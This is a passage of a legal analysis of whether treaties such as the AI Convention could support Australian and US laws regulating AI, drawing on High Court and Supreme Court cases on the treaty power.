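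A country that joined such an agreement could cite it to support a national ban on training new frontier models, but not to support clause D as written, because licensing a training run above the limit would breach the agreement. Licences would make sense only for the smaller runs that the draft allows under monitoring. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, comes closer to clause D by combining national licensing with an international treaty, but it is a policy plan, not a treaty text.

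### Political commitments

Governments have also made or proposed non-binding commitments on AI. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, contrasts the AI Convention with earlier soft-law instruments because the Convention imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it. A constitutional power to implement treaties normally requires legally binding obligations.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord is not a treaty, because treaties bind states and international organisations, and this is an arrangement between a president and American companies. With no treaty to implement, Congress would have to rely on its ordinary powers to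 enact the same requirements.

The Manchester Compact is still only a proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Whatever its name, it will be a treaty if countries write binding duties into it and ratify it. If their leaders only endorse a declaration at a summit, a central government could cite it as evidence that other countries care about frontier AI, but not as a legal obligation to license developers.

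## Australia: how far can Parliament go by implementing a treaty?

The Australian Parliament can use a treaty to legislate in fields that the states normally control. Section 51(xxix) of the constitution gives it power over "external affairs", and since 1983 the High Court has held that this lets Parliament implement a treaty on any subject. Parliament's powers over corporations and communications don't fully support the example bill, mainly where it covers state agencies (clause C) and partnerships, sole traders and charities (clause A). The external affairs power could fill much of that gap.

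Van Son's *The Australian Constitution* explains that no treaty is self-executing in Australia, so Parliament must pass a statute to give it domestic effect. If someone challenges the statute, the High Court compares it with the treaty. Judges have disagreed since 1936 about which treaties can support a statute and how closely the statute must follow the treaty.

### Burgess: a pilot without a licence

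In *R v Burgess* (1936), Henry Goya Henry challenged his conviction for flying within one state while his pilot's licence was suspended. The national government had made its flying regulations to carry out a 1919 convention on air navigation. All five judges agreed that Parliament could implement the convention under section 51(xxix), but Henry won because the regulations departed too far from the convention's terms. The government then amended the regulations, and the Court upheld the new version when Henry brought another challenge in 1939 (Byrnes, 1985, *The Implementation of Treaties in Australia After the Tasmanian Dams Case*).

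Three of the judges doubted that any subject was unsuitable for a treaty. Two of them, Evatt and McTiernan, would even have let Parliament carry out non-binding recommendations of bodies like the International Labour Organization. Justice Dixon was more cautious, and thought it "an extreme view" that ministers could give Parliament power over an internal matter merely by promising another country to regulate it. But he accepted the flying convention because aviation was plainly international.

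### Koowarta: discrimination inside one state

John Koowarta belonged to a group of Aboriginal people who wanted to graze cattle on leased land in Queensland. A national commission agreed to buy the lease for them, but the state's lands minister refused consent because the Queensland government opposed Aboriginal people acquiring large areas. Koowarta sued under the national Racial Discrimination Act 1975. Queensland argued that the Act was invalid because it regulated how Australians treated one another within Australia.

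In 1982 the High Court upheld the Act, which carried out the 1965 convention on racial discrimination, by four votes to three. Justices Mason, Murphy and Brennan thought a genuine treaty duty was enough to support it. Justice Stephen, whose vote they needed for a majority, also required the treaty's subject to be of international concern, and he found that racial discrimination was.

Chief Justice Gibbs, in the minority, argued that a domestic matter did not become an external affair merely because a treaty mentioned it, and that the national government could seek the states' cooperation. Byrnes objects that, on this view, Australia could have a duty under customary international law that the states refused to perform and Parliament had no power to perform for them.

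The Act also shows that Parliament can pass such a law before Australia ratifies the treaty. Parliament passed the Act in June 1975, and Australia ratified the treaty on 30 September, according to the ACT Law Society. The Act took effect only at the end of October, once the treaty bound Australia.

### The Tasmanian dam

In 1978 Tasmania's state-owned electricity commission proposed a dam that would have flooded much of the Franklin River. The national government nominated the area as a World Heritage site in 1981, at the state's request, and the World Heritage Committee listed it in December 1982. By then, a new Tasmanian government had decided to build the dam. Environmental Law Australia's *Tasmanian Dam Case* recounts how Labor promised during the 1983 election to stop the dam, won, and passed a statute prohibiting it. The Court upheld the ban on construction on 1 July 1983 by four votes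 to three, but struck down some other restrictions.

The majority (Mason, Murphy, Brennan and Deane) dropped Stephen's requirement of international concern and held that Parliament could implement any genuine treaty Australia had made, whatever its subject. The minority kept the requirement and found that the World Heritage Convention didn't meet it. Justice Wilson noted that only 74 countries had joined, slightly fewer than half the members of the United Nations. By that standard, the AI Convention, with a single ratification, would be very unlikely to meet the requirement.

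The judges also disagreed about whether the convention imposed any duty. The High Court of Australia's *Commonwealth of Australia v State of Tasmania* (1983) sets out Article 5, under which each party "shall endeavour, in so far as possible, and as appropriate for each country" to protect its heritage. Gibbs and Wilson thought this wording was not binding. The majority held that Australia could choose its methods but was obliged to choose in good faith and to act. This matters for AI because Articles 15 and 16 of the AI Convention contain very similar phrases.

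Tasmania also relied on the convention's federal clause, Article 34, under which a central government need only make recommendations on matters within the states' jurisdiction. The majority replied that a court must first ask whether the national Parliament has power to carry out the duty. Section 51(xxix) gave Parliament that power, so Australia had the same obligations as a country without states, even though Tasmania could also legislate.

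Justice Dawson disagreed. Protecting the site meant weighing the environment against Tasmania's need for electricity, and he thought the constitution left most of that judgment to the state. A state could make a similar argument about AI in its hospitals, where a health department must weigh the risks of diagnostic software against waiting times. Byrnes answers that Article 34 refers to legal jurisdiction, not to which government is best placed to decide.

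### Richardson: duties that might exist

Four years later the national government set up an inquiry into whether two Tasmanian forests deserved World Heritage protection. The statute that set up the inquiry banned activities that might damage the forests until it finished, although nobody yet knew whether the convention protected them. In *Richardson v Forestry Commission* (1988), the Court upheld the interim ban by five votes to two. Mason, by then Chief Justice, and Brennan reasoned that Parliament could act on duties that Australia "reasonably apprehended" as well as those it was sure of.

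They also said that Parliament can choose the means of carrying out a treaty, provided that a court could reasonably consider them "appropriate and adapted" to that end. The dissenters, Deane and Gaudron, accepted this test but thought the law failed it. Deane found the restrictions disproportionate to the convention's purpose.

If the national government suspected that a state police force's face recognition system violated privacy, *Richardson* could support an Act of Parliament suspending the system while an inquiry investigated. A ban on all police software for the same period would be much more vulnerable to Deane's objection.

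### The 1996 labour case

In 1993 Parliament rewrote the national employment statute, relying mainly on international labour conventions. The new rules covered minimum wages, equal pay, dismissal, parental leave and the right to strike. Three states challenged them. In the *Industrial Relations Act Case* (1996) the Court upheld most of the rules and confirmed that a treaty's subject need not be of special international concern.

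But five of the judges, in a joint judgment, made the test of precision stricter. They adopted constitutional scholar Leslie Zines's point that a treaty "to promote full employment" could not support a particular employment policy, because countries might pursue that goal in contradictory ways. A law must follow a scheme that the treaty defines with "sufficient specificity to direct the general course" that countries are to take. NATSILS's *The External Affairs Power as a Constitutional Basis for Commonwealth Intervention*, a June 2025 opinion by two barristers, quotes this passage as the main authority on vague treaties.

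The Court also struck down part of the statute for going further than its treaty. The 1982 convention on dismissal requires an employer to have a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct, or with the needs of the business. Parliament had added that such a reason was not valid if the dismissal was "harsh, unjust or unreasonable". That standard came from Australian labour law, not from the convention, so the external affairs power did not support it.

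### The tests in order

Together these cases produce three tests for a law that relies on a treaty:

1. **Australia has made a genuine treaty that binds it.** Gibbs called the requirement of good faith "a frail shield", because a court will rarely find that ministers made a treaty just to gain power. A treaty that Australia has only signed imposes no duty to carry it out.
2. **The treaty contains a duty precise enough to direct a course of action.** It need not be as exact as a contract, and it may leave countries some discretion.
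3. **A court could reasonably consider the law appropriate and adapted to that duty.** Parliament may carry out only part of a treaty, as long as what it leaves out doesn't make the law inconsistent with the treaty as a whole.

Under the second and third tests, a treaty must set the course, but Parliament may choose the means. A duty to "promote trustworthy AI" sets no course, because one country could carry it out with subsidies and another with bans, so it would support neither. A duty to assess risks to human rights before using an AI system does set a course, and Parliament could then choose the form of the assessment, the deadline and the penalty.

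### Freedoms, property and state governments

A law that passes these tests must still comply with the rest of the constitution. Parliament can't use a treaty to restrict the free exercise of religion or freedom of trade between the states. It must pay fair compensation if it acquires property, which could include making developers hand over their models to a regulator. The High Court has inferred a freedom of political communication from the constitution. Clause B, which makes companies disclose that a chatbot is a machine, would affect campaign chatbots, but requiring a short notice is probably easy to justify.

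Clause C also raises a problem under *Melbourne Corporation v Commonwealth* (1947). Parliament had tried to make state governments and local councils use the national government's bank. The Court held that a national law may not single out the states for special burdens or impair their ability to function as governments. In 1996 it applied this rule to the employment statute, holding that Parliament could set minimum wages for most state employees but could not decide whom a state employed, how many people it employed, or the terms on which its ministers, judges and highest-ranking officials served.

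A duty to assess software interferes much less than that. Clause C is vulnerable because it applies only to state agencies, which makes it look like a special burden on them. Parliament could largely remove the objection by placing the same duties on national agencies. It should also avoid giving a national regulator a veto over the systems that a state uses for central functions, such as advising its cabinet or running its courts.

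### Recommendations and "matters of international concern"

The 1996 case allowed Parliament, to a limited extent, to rely on documents that aren't treaties. Two International Labour Organization recommendations, on equal pay and on discrimination at work, spelled out duties in conventions that Australia had ratified. The Court held that Parliament could implement the recommendations because they were suitable ways of giving effect to those conventions. It left open whether a recommendation alone could support a law. In a 2009 case, Justice Heydon said the better view was that it could not.

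Some judges have gone further and suggested that Parliament can legislate on any matter of international concern, even if no treaty exists. Edson's *Section 51(xxix) of the Australian Constitution and 'Matters of International Concern'* traces how international concern gradually became a possible source of power in its own right, after Stephen had used it in *Koowarta* mainly to limit the treaty power. A Federal Court judge accepted this broader power in a 2002 disability discrimination case.

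The High Court was much less comfortable with relying on international concern in *XYZ v Commonwealth* (2006). An Australian faced charges under a national statute for sexual offences against a child in Thailand. Five of seven judges upheld the statute, four because the conduct took place outside Australia and Justice Kirby because of Australia's relations with other countries. None of the five decided whether international concern was enough to support a law, and Chief Justice Gleeson remarked on how many topics it might cover.

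The two dissenters, Callinan and Heydon, did address the argument and doubted it. They pointed out that communism was obviously a matter of international concern in the 1950s, yet nobody had used that argument to defend the law that banned the Australian Communist Party and that the Court struck down in 1951. Edson thinks the doctrine adds little in practice, because a subject that really concerns other countries will usually affect Australia's foreign relations, which Parliament can already regulate.

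A declaration by world leaders about frontier AI would therefore be a risky basis for clause D, the licence for developers of the most capable models. But *XYZ* also confirms that Parliament can regulate things that happen outside Australia, even without a treaty or declaration. Foreign companies train nearly all frontier models abroad, so Parliament could require them to hold a licence on that ground as well as under the corporations power. Enforcing the requirement against a company with no Australian office or assets would be harder.

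### Article 17 at work

Parliament has already used the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to regulate computers. The preamble of the Privacy Act 1988 cites Australia's duty to protect privacy under Article 17. It also cites a recommendation on data protection from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Act at first covered national agencies, and Parliament extended it to much of the private sector in 2000.

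An amendment due to take effect on 10 December 2026 will bring the Act close to clause A by requiring organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. As a matter of policy, however, the Act exempts most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less and leaves most state agencies to state law. The High Court hasn't decided how far Parliament could go by relying on Article 17 alone.

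Parliament used Article 17 more forcefully against Tasmania. Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about the state's criminal laws against sex between men. In March 1994 the committee found that the laws violated his privacy under the Covenant. Tasmania refused to repeal them, so Parliament passed the Human Rights (Sexual Conduct) Act 1994. Its main provision protects the private sexual conduct of consenting adults from any law that arbitrarily interferes with privacy within the meaning of Article 17. Attorney-General Michael Lavarch told Parliament that the bill expressed the government's own belief in the Covenant's standards and was no "servile capitulation" to an international body.

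The Act left Tasmania's laws in place but gave people a national right that would prevail over them if a court found that the two conflicted. In 1997 the High Court let Toonen's partner, Rodney Croome, bring a case to settle whether they did, but Tasmania repealed its laws before the judges could rule.

The Act was hard to challenge because it repeated the treaty's own standard. Parliament could do the same for AI by forbidding state agencies to use systems that arbitrarily interfere with privacy. Such a law would be safer than clause C under the external affairs power, but less useful, because agencies would learn what "arbitrarily" meant only from lawsuits.

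### Counsel's advice on child rights

The 2025 opinion that quotes the 1996 test of precision is a good guide to how Australian lawyers would defend an AI law. NATSILS, the national body for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal services, published it. Barristers Kate Eastman and Emma Dunlop considered whether Parliament could rely on the Convention on the Rights of the Child to set minimum standards for how state criminal systems treat children. For each proposed rule, they looked for a binding duty, asked how precise it was, and compared the duty with the proposed law.

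The least precise duty concerned the age of criminal responsibility. Article 40 of the convention says countries "shall seek to promote" a minimum age but doesn't specify one. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has encouraged countries to set it at 14 or higher. Counsel concluded that Parliament could choose 14, because adopting the committee's recommendation was a suitable way to give effect to the article.

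That conclusion goes beyond the 1996 case, as the opinion acknowledges. Governments, employers and workers adopt the International Labour Organization's recommendations at its annual conference, whereas the children's committee is a group of independent experts. Counsel thought the Court's reasoning could extend to the committee's recommendations because the convention itself empowers it to make them. The High Court might not agree, but if it did, Parliament could make far more use of expert committees' advice on AI, such as the racial discrimination committee's recommendation that governments assess police algorithms before and during use.

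Counsel were more doubtful about a proposed ban on holding children in adult prisons. Australia ratified the convention with a reservation that excluded the duty to separate children from adults, so NATSILS concluded that Parliament couldn't rely on that duty. Even if Australia withdrew the reservation, an absolute ban would be open to challenge, because the convention makes an exception where separation isn't in the child's best interests. Counsel also thought that expressly non-binding UN prison rules gave no solid basis for a law.

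### Testing the example bill

#### Under the Covenant

Part of clause A would be valid under the Covenant today. Parliament could rely on Article 26, on discrimination, to make a self-employed recruiter check hiring software for bias by race or sex. The international convention on discrimination at work, which Australia has also ratified, gives further support, and in 1996 the High Court accepted laws based on it. But Parliament would have to rewrite the clause around privacy and equality for people outside the corporations power.

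Clause C has a reasonable chance of being upheld for systems that seriously affect those rights, such as face recognition in public places. A state could argue that assessments are one of several ways to protect privacy. Parliament's best reply is that the Covenant requires countries to prevent violations as well as remedy them, and an agency is unlikely to prevent violations it hasn't looked for. The clause's complaints procedure has firmer support because Article 2 expressly requires an effective remedy.

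#### Under the AI Convention

Joining the AI Convention would strengthen clause C considerably, because Article 16 expressly covers risk assessment and testing. After the *Tasmanian Dam* decision, phrases like "where appropriate" shouldn't defeat the argument by themselves. But the treaty isn't in force. Parliament would have to wait until it is before legislating, or give the statute a later start date, as it did with the Racial Discrimination Act.

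For clause A, much would depend on Australia's declaration about the private sector. If the declaration applied the main chapters to private companies, Article 16 would also support risk assessments by partnerships and sole traders. The weaker option allows a voluntary code, which is close to the freedom of choice that concerned the Court in 1996.

Clause B would rest on Article 15, under which countries "shall seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with AI. Counsel accepted equally soft wording in the children's convention, but relied on the committee's advice to make it specific. The AI Convention has no such expert committee. Its parties will meet in a conference that can recommend how to apply the treaty, and a recommendation on chatbots would help Parliament a good deal. In the meantime, the communications power already covers nearly all of clause B.

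The federal clause could undermine much of this. If Australia ratified with the Article 33 reservation, the reasoning in *Tasmanian Dam* might still apply. But the federal clause in the World Heritage Convention applied automatically, whereas Australia would have chosen to make this reservation. According to the 2025 advice, a duty that Australia has excluded is not a source of legislative power.

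| | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, now | AI Convention, if in force and binding on Australia |
|---|---|---|
| **A: private high-risk AI** | Partly; discrimination and privacy, not safety in general | Mostly, for risks to human rights, if Australia applies the main chapters to companies |
| **B: telling people they are dealing with AI** | Hardly at all | Arguably; the duty is soft |
| **C: state agencies' own AI** | Arguably, for systems that seriously affect rights | Probably, for the same systems, unless Australia uses the federal clause |
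| **D: licences for frontier developers** | Very weakly, through the right to life | Hardly at all |

### Can ministers create power by signing?

Gibbs warned in *Koowarta* that if Parliament could implement any treaty, ministers could give it "unlimited legislative power" by choosing which treaties to make. He thought the constitution's division of powers would eventually disappear.

Among the judges on the other side, Murphy had said in an earlier case that without the power to keep its promises Australia would be "an international cripple". Mason objected that the alternative would make judges decide whether a subject was of enough international concern, a political judgment he thought ministers should make. Parliament of Australia's *Interpretation of the external affairs power and reform proposals* adds a practical difficulty that a constitutional commission raised in 1988. A later state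 government might repeal a state law that carried out a treaty, leaving Australia in breach and Parliament powerless to fix it.

Gibbs was right that no subject is now beyond the power, but the 1996 case limits what a government can gain from a vague treaty. Politics has also restrained governments. In 1983 Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser refused to use the power to stop the Tasmanian dam, although the area was already on the World Heritage list. The AI Convention's private sector declaration comes closest to what Gibbs feared, because Australian ministers alone would make it.

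Opponents of the power have tried to amend the constitution. In 1984 Peter Durack, a former attorney-general, introduced a bill to limit the power's use within Australia to people and things with a substantial relationship to other countries, or to movement in and out of Australia. His amendment would probably have let Parliament license a foreign AI developer, but not use a treaty to regulate a state school's software. A constitutional convention rejected the proposal in 1985. A decade later, the Senate committee concluded that no amendment was likely to pass without support from both main parties, and recommended better scrutiny of treaties instead.

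The government adopted much of that approach in May 1996. It now normally tables a treaty in Parliament at least 15 sitting days before binding Australia, or 20 for a major treaty, with an analysis of the duties, how Australia will carry them out, and the costs. A committee of both houses examines the treaty and takes evidence, including from the states. The government also created a Treaties Council for the prime minister and the heads of the state and territory governments, but the council has met only once.

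These reforms don't fully answer Gibbs's objection, because they are only government policy and neither Parliament nor a state can veto ratification. But they make it harder for ministers to acquire power unnoticed. Before Australia joined the AI Convention, the states would have a chance to ask whether the government planned to use the federal clause and which state agencies it hoped to regulate.

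### From guardrails to national standards

Australian governments have changed position on AI legislation more than once. In September 2024 the national government published a paper proposing ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping, human oversight and telling people when they are dealing with AI. The government asked whether to add them to existing laws, pass a framework law or enact a single AI statute. The paper referred to Australia's international human rights obligations in identifying high-risk uses. A statute that kept this link would be easier to defend under the external affairs power than one that only listed dangerous products.

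The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 moved away from the proposal and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reversed course again on 15 July 2026, when he announced national AI standards under a single framework and a new Office of AI in his department. Legislation is expected in early 2027. The standards are likely to cover energy and water use by large data centres, the rights of artists, and responsible use of AI.

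Five days later the government listed its priorities for consumer safety, including a digital duty of care for AI companies, further privacy reform, safer AI at work and a framework for automated decisions by national agencies. In August Parliament set up a joint committee on AI, which is due to report on 30 November.

Baker McKenzie's account of these announcements mentions neither a constitutional basis for the standards nor the AI Convention. The government may not need a treaty for most of what it has described, because companies run large data centres and sell most AI products, and Parliament can regulate federal agencies. The external affairs power would matter more if Parliament removed the privacy law exemption for small businesses, many of which aren't companies. It would matter most if the government extended its rules on automated decisions to state police forces, schools and hospitals,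 which it has not proposed.

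## United States: can a treaty widen the powers of Congress?

In the United States, as in Australia, a treaty can let the national legislature regulate subjects that would otherwise belong to the states. The Supreme Court established this in a 1920 case about migratory birds and has never overruled the decision. But in 2014 three justices wanted to narrow the power, and the Senate has approved human rights treaties only on terms that protect the states' existing powers. Congress also needs a treaty less than the Australian Parliament does, because its commerce power already supports most of the example bill.

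### Three clauses of the Constitution

Article II of the Constitution lets the president make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", alongside the Constitution and federal statutes, and state judges must apply them even when state law conflicts. The Necessary and Proper Clause, in Article I, lets Congress pass laws for "carrying into Execution" its own powers and any others the Constitution gives the national government.

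These clauses leave open whether a treaty may cover a subject on which Congress could not otherwise legislate. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the national government. A state can argue that a treaty must respect that reservation, but the national government can answer that the Constitution gave it the power to make treaties.

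### The migratory birds

In March 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds. Lofgren explains in *Missouri v. Holland* that hunters were killing the birds indiscriminately and that key states were unable or unwilling to stop them. Within about two years, federal district courts in Arkansas and Kansas held the act unconstitutional. They reasoned that each state owned the wild birds within its borders on behalf of its people, and that the commerce power didn't let Congress displace the state's control. The Supreme Court never ruled on the 1913 act.

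In 1916 the United States made a treaty on migratory birds with Great Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign relations. The treaty described the birds as a source of food and destroyers of harmful insects, set closed seasons for hunting, and committed both governments to propose the necessary laws. Congress passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act in 1918, which banned killing, capturing or selling the birds except as federal regulations allowed. In *Bond v. United States*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Kloster (2013) cites evidence that the government negotiated the treaty precisely to get around the district court rulings.

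Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the new act. The state argued that if Congress couldn't regulate the birds by itself, it couldn't do so by first obtaining Britain's agreement. The Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two, and the dissenters gave no reasons.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *State of Missouri v. Holland* (1920). His reasoning had four main steps:

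1. The Constitution expressly gives the national government the power to make treaties, so the Tenth Amendment alone could not decide the case.
2. If the treaty was valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute", because the statute was a necessary and proper means of carrying it out.
3. The failure of the 1913 act proved nothing about the treaty. Some urgent national matters might lie beyond an ordinary act of Congress but within reach of a treaty followed by an act.
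4. The treaty broke no express prohibition in the Constitution. Missouri could rely only on "some invisible radiation from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment", which was not enough.

Holmes added that the birds had only just arrived in Missouri and might be a thousand miles away in a week. The states could not protect them, and the United States could do so only with another country's help. He didn't make clear whether the result depended on these facts. If it did, *Holland* lets Congress regulate things that cross borders, such as frontier models, but perhaps not a school's marking software.

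The second step is a single sentence, and it has drawn most of the later criticism. Golove (2000), in *Treaty-Making and the Nation*, argues that the justices knew how far their reasoning might go. Two years before *Holland*, the Court had struck down a federal law on child labour. While the Court was considering *Holland*, the Senate was debating the Treaty of Versailles, which was widely expected to lead to international labour conventions. Congress might then have used a treaty to pass the kind of child labour law that the Court had struck down. Congress never had to try, because in 1941 the Court overruled the child labour decision and let Congress regulate working conditions under the commerce power.

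### Individual rights, and treaties that need a statute

A treaty can widen the subjects on which Congress may legislate, but it doesn't remove constitutional rights. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned two civilian women who had killed their husbands, American servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. International agreements let American military courts try the women, but the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to an ordinary jury trial. Justice Black, writing for four justices, said that no agreement with a foreign country could free Congress or the president from the Constitution's restraints. He distinguished *Holland*, saying that the people and the states had given the treaty power to the national government, so the Tenth Amendment was no barrier to it.

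*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned treaties that are not self-executing. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners, including José Medellín, of their right to contact their consulate, and had ordered American courts to review their cases. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international duty to obey the judgment, but held that the relevant treaties didn't make it enforceable in American courts. The president couldn't make it enforceable by himself, because it is up to Congress to turn such a treaty into domestic law.

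The AI Convention would almost certainly not be self-executing, since it requires governments to "adopt or maintain" measures of their own choosing. If the United States ratified it, no judge could order an employer to test its hiring software under Article 16, and an executive order couldn't create that duty either. Congress would have to pass a statute, which someone could then challenge as exceeding Congress's powers.

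### A chemical weapon on a door knob

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered her closest friend's baby. Over several months, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered only a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. Because the government no longer relied on the commerce power, the case seemed likely to make the Supreme Court reconsider *Holland*.

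In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled for Bond, but six of them avoided the constitutional question. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should not read a federal statute as covering purely local crimes unless Congress clearly says so, and he found no such statement in the 1998 act. He pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. He also stressed that the decision did not limit federal power over terrorism and mass poisoning.

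The other three justices thought that the statute plainly covered what Bond had done and that applying it to her was unconstitutional. Each wrote separately:

- **Scalia**, joined by Thomas, attacked the second step in Holmes's reasoning. The Constitution gives the president and Senate power "to make Treaties", and Congress can help by, for example, paying negotiators. But once they have made a treaty, Congress must find its power to carry it out elsewhere in the Constitution. Otherwise, he warned, Congress could reverse *Lopez* through a treaty with Latvia that banned guns near schools.
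- **Thomas**, joined by Scalia and for the most part by Alito, would limit the treaties themselves. He thought they could cover dealings between nations, such as war, trade and the treatment of foreigners, but not purely domestic affairs. He considered the treaty in *Holland* valid because the birds crossed a border.
- **Alito** accepted that controlling real chemical weapons is a matter of great international concern. But if the convention required the United States to make a crime of what Bond did, he thought it went beyond the treaty power to that extent.

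Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, stresses that few justices would have changed the law. Three wanted courts to enforce limits on the subjects of treaties, and only two held Scalia's view of the Necessary and Proper Clause. *Holland* therefore still binds lower courts.

Under the majority's rule of interpretation, a court might decline to apply clause A to a church that sorts requests for charity with free software, even if Congress applied the clause to anyone who uses "an AI system". Congress could avoid the problem by naming such bodies in the act. Opinio Juris' *Silences in the Bond Case* (2014) criticises the majority for not asking whether courts should read a treaty-implementing statute differently from an ordinary one. A broad reading may be more appropriate if a narrow one would leave the country in breach of the treaty.

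### Courts and justices since 2014

Federal appeals courts have continued to apply *Holland*, mostly in cases about Americans who sexually abuse children abroad. A federal statute makes this a crime even if no one pays for the sex act. The government defends the statute partly as a way to carry out a UN protocol on child prostitution and pornography. In a 2019 case about an American who had been living in Vietnam, the D.C. Circuit upheld the statute as "rationally related" to the protocol.

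The Sixth Circuit was less comfortable with this power in *United States v. Micky Rife*, a 2022 case that arose in Cambodia. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) explains that the judges thought the statute went beyond Congress's power over foreign commerce but upheld it as a means of carrying out the treaty, though they remarked in a footnote that *Holland* "might rest on shaky ground".

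In February 2025, the Third Circuit upheld the same statute on both grounds in *U.S. v. Clay*. The defendant had abused his adopted daughter while living in Haiti. According to the headnotes published with the decision, Congress may go beyond a treaty's minimum requirements, but it may not defend a constitutionally doubtful statute by pointing to a treaty that is only tangentially related. This test is fairly generous, much like the Australian one. But the crimes took place abroad, where no American state had a competing claim to legislate, so these cases only modestly support a law on what happens inside Michigan.

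A Michigan case produced the opposite result. It involved the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that an American AI statute would be most likely to cite today. Prosecutors had charged a doctor and others over the genital mutilation of young girls at a clinic. In *United States of America v. Jumana Nagarwala, et al* (2018), a federal trial judge in Michigan, Bernard Friedman, held that the federal ban on the practice was not rationally related to the Covenant's articles on sexual equality and the protection of children. He added that even if it were, Congress could not use the treaty to punish a local crime.

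The second reason goes further than *Bond*, in which the majority only interpreted a statute. The first is also open to question, because Article 24 of the Covenant entitles every child to protection. But no higher court corrected the ruling. The Department of Justice stopped defending the statute in 2019, and Congress later rewrote the ban to require a connection with interstate or foreign commerce. If the Covenant couldn't support a law against injuring children, lawyers would struggle to persuade a judge like Friedman that its privacy article supports compulsory risk assessments for a city's software.

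Four justices who joined the Court after *Bond* have since accepted a statement favourable to *Holland*. *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) concerned a federal law on custody cases involving Native American children. Justice Barrett's opinion repeated an earlier observation, taken from *Holland*, that treaties can authorise Congress to deal with matters it otherwise could not. Faegre Drinker (2023), a law firm, lists Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Jackson among the justices who joined her. The Court didn't need the remark to decide the case, and made it while discussing Indian tribes, over which Congress has unusually broad powers. The remark is weak evidence of how these justices would vote on an AI treaty, but it gives no sign that they want to overrule *Holland*.

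### Can a treaty let Congress command the states?

Congress may not order states to regulate on its behalf, even on a subject within its powers. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress couldn't make local police chiefs run background checks on people buying handguns. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting.

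The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether Congress can give orders to state governments to carry out a treaty. Supporters of national power can cite Justice Black's view that the Tenth Amendment is no barrier to the treaty power. They can also point to the consular rights treaty at issue in *Medellín*, which already requires state police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate.

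I think the stronger argument is that a treaty does not let Congress command the states. The rule against commanding states limits the means Congress may use on any subject, so a treaty that adds a new subject doesn't obviously add a new means. In *Printz* the Court said that a law which violates state sovereignty is not a "proper" way of carrying out a federal power, and that reasoning applies equally to the treaty power. *Holland* is not a precedent for commanding states, because a federal warden enforced the bird regulations and no Missouri official had to do anything.

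Clause C would make state agencies assess their own AI systems rather than police private companies. In *Reno v. Condon*, the Court allowed Congress to regulate states as owners of driver databases, but it noted that the law also covered private businesses that resold the data. It left open whether Congress may single out the states. In *Brackeen*, the Court rejected the claim that the child custody law unlawfully commanded state officials (SCOTUSblog, *Haaland v. Brackeen*, 2023), partly because some of the duties also applied to private parties.

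Congress could therefore protect clause C by combining it with clause A in a single duty on every organisation, public or private, that uses high-risk AI. To implement the clause's complaints procedure, Congress can probably require an agency to answer complaints about its own software, but ordering a state to set up a new regulator would look much more like the law in *New York*. Congress could send unresolved complaints to a federal office instead.

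### Was Holmes right?

Rosenkranz (2014) praised Scalia's opinion in *Bond v. United States* as a masterpiece and wants the Court to overrule *Holland*. He had already made the opinion's textual argument in a 2005 article. Another critic, Curtis Bradley, argued in 1998 that treaties should be subject to the same federalism limits as statutes. Many modern treaties regulate how a country treats its own people, so a treaty power without limits on subject could reach almost anything a state does.

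The textual argument is neat but has an awkward result. Everyone in the debate accepts that some treaties are self-executing and override state law without any statute. If Scalia was right, the president and two-thirds of the Senate could sometimes regulate a subject that the president and both houses of Congress could not. Scalia replied that a self-executing treaty is a much less convenient way to seize power, because it must contain all the details and Congress can't adjust them later by ordinary legislation. This practical difference doesn't explain why the Constitution would let a detailed treaty regulate a subject but stop Congress from passing the statute needed to carry out a more general treaty on the same subject.

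Golove and Martin Lederman, writing on Just Security after the decision, objected that the same reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause would endanger many federal laws unrelated to treaties. They also cited *Neely v. Henkel* (1901), where a unanimous Court accepted Congress's power to carry out treaties. Scalia dismissed that case in a footnote as equally unreasoned.

The historical evidence is more evenly balanced than either side suggests. Golove shows that the national government relied on treaties from the 1790s to override state laws that prevented foreigners from owning land, which makes *Holland* less surprising. But those treaties protected foreigners, so they also fit Thomas's view that a treaty must concern dealings with other countries. These early treaties offer little direct support for a treaty about how an American city treats its own residents.

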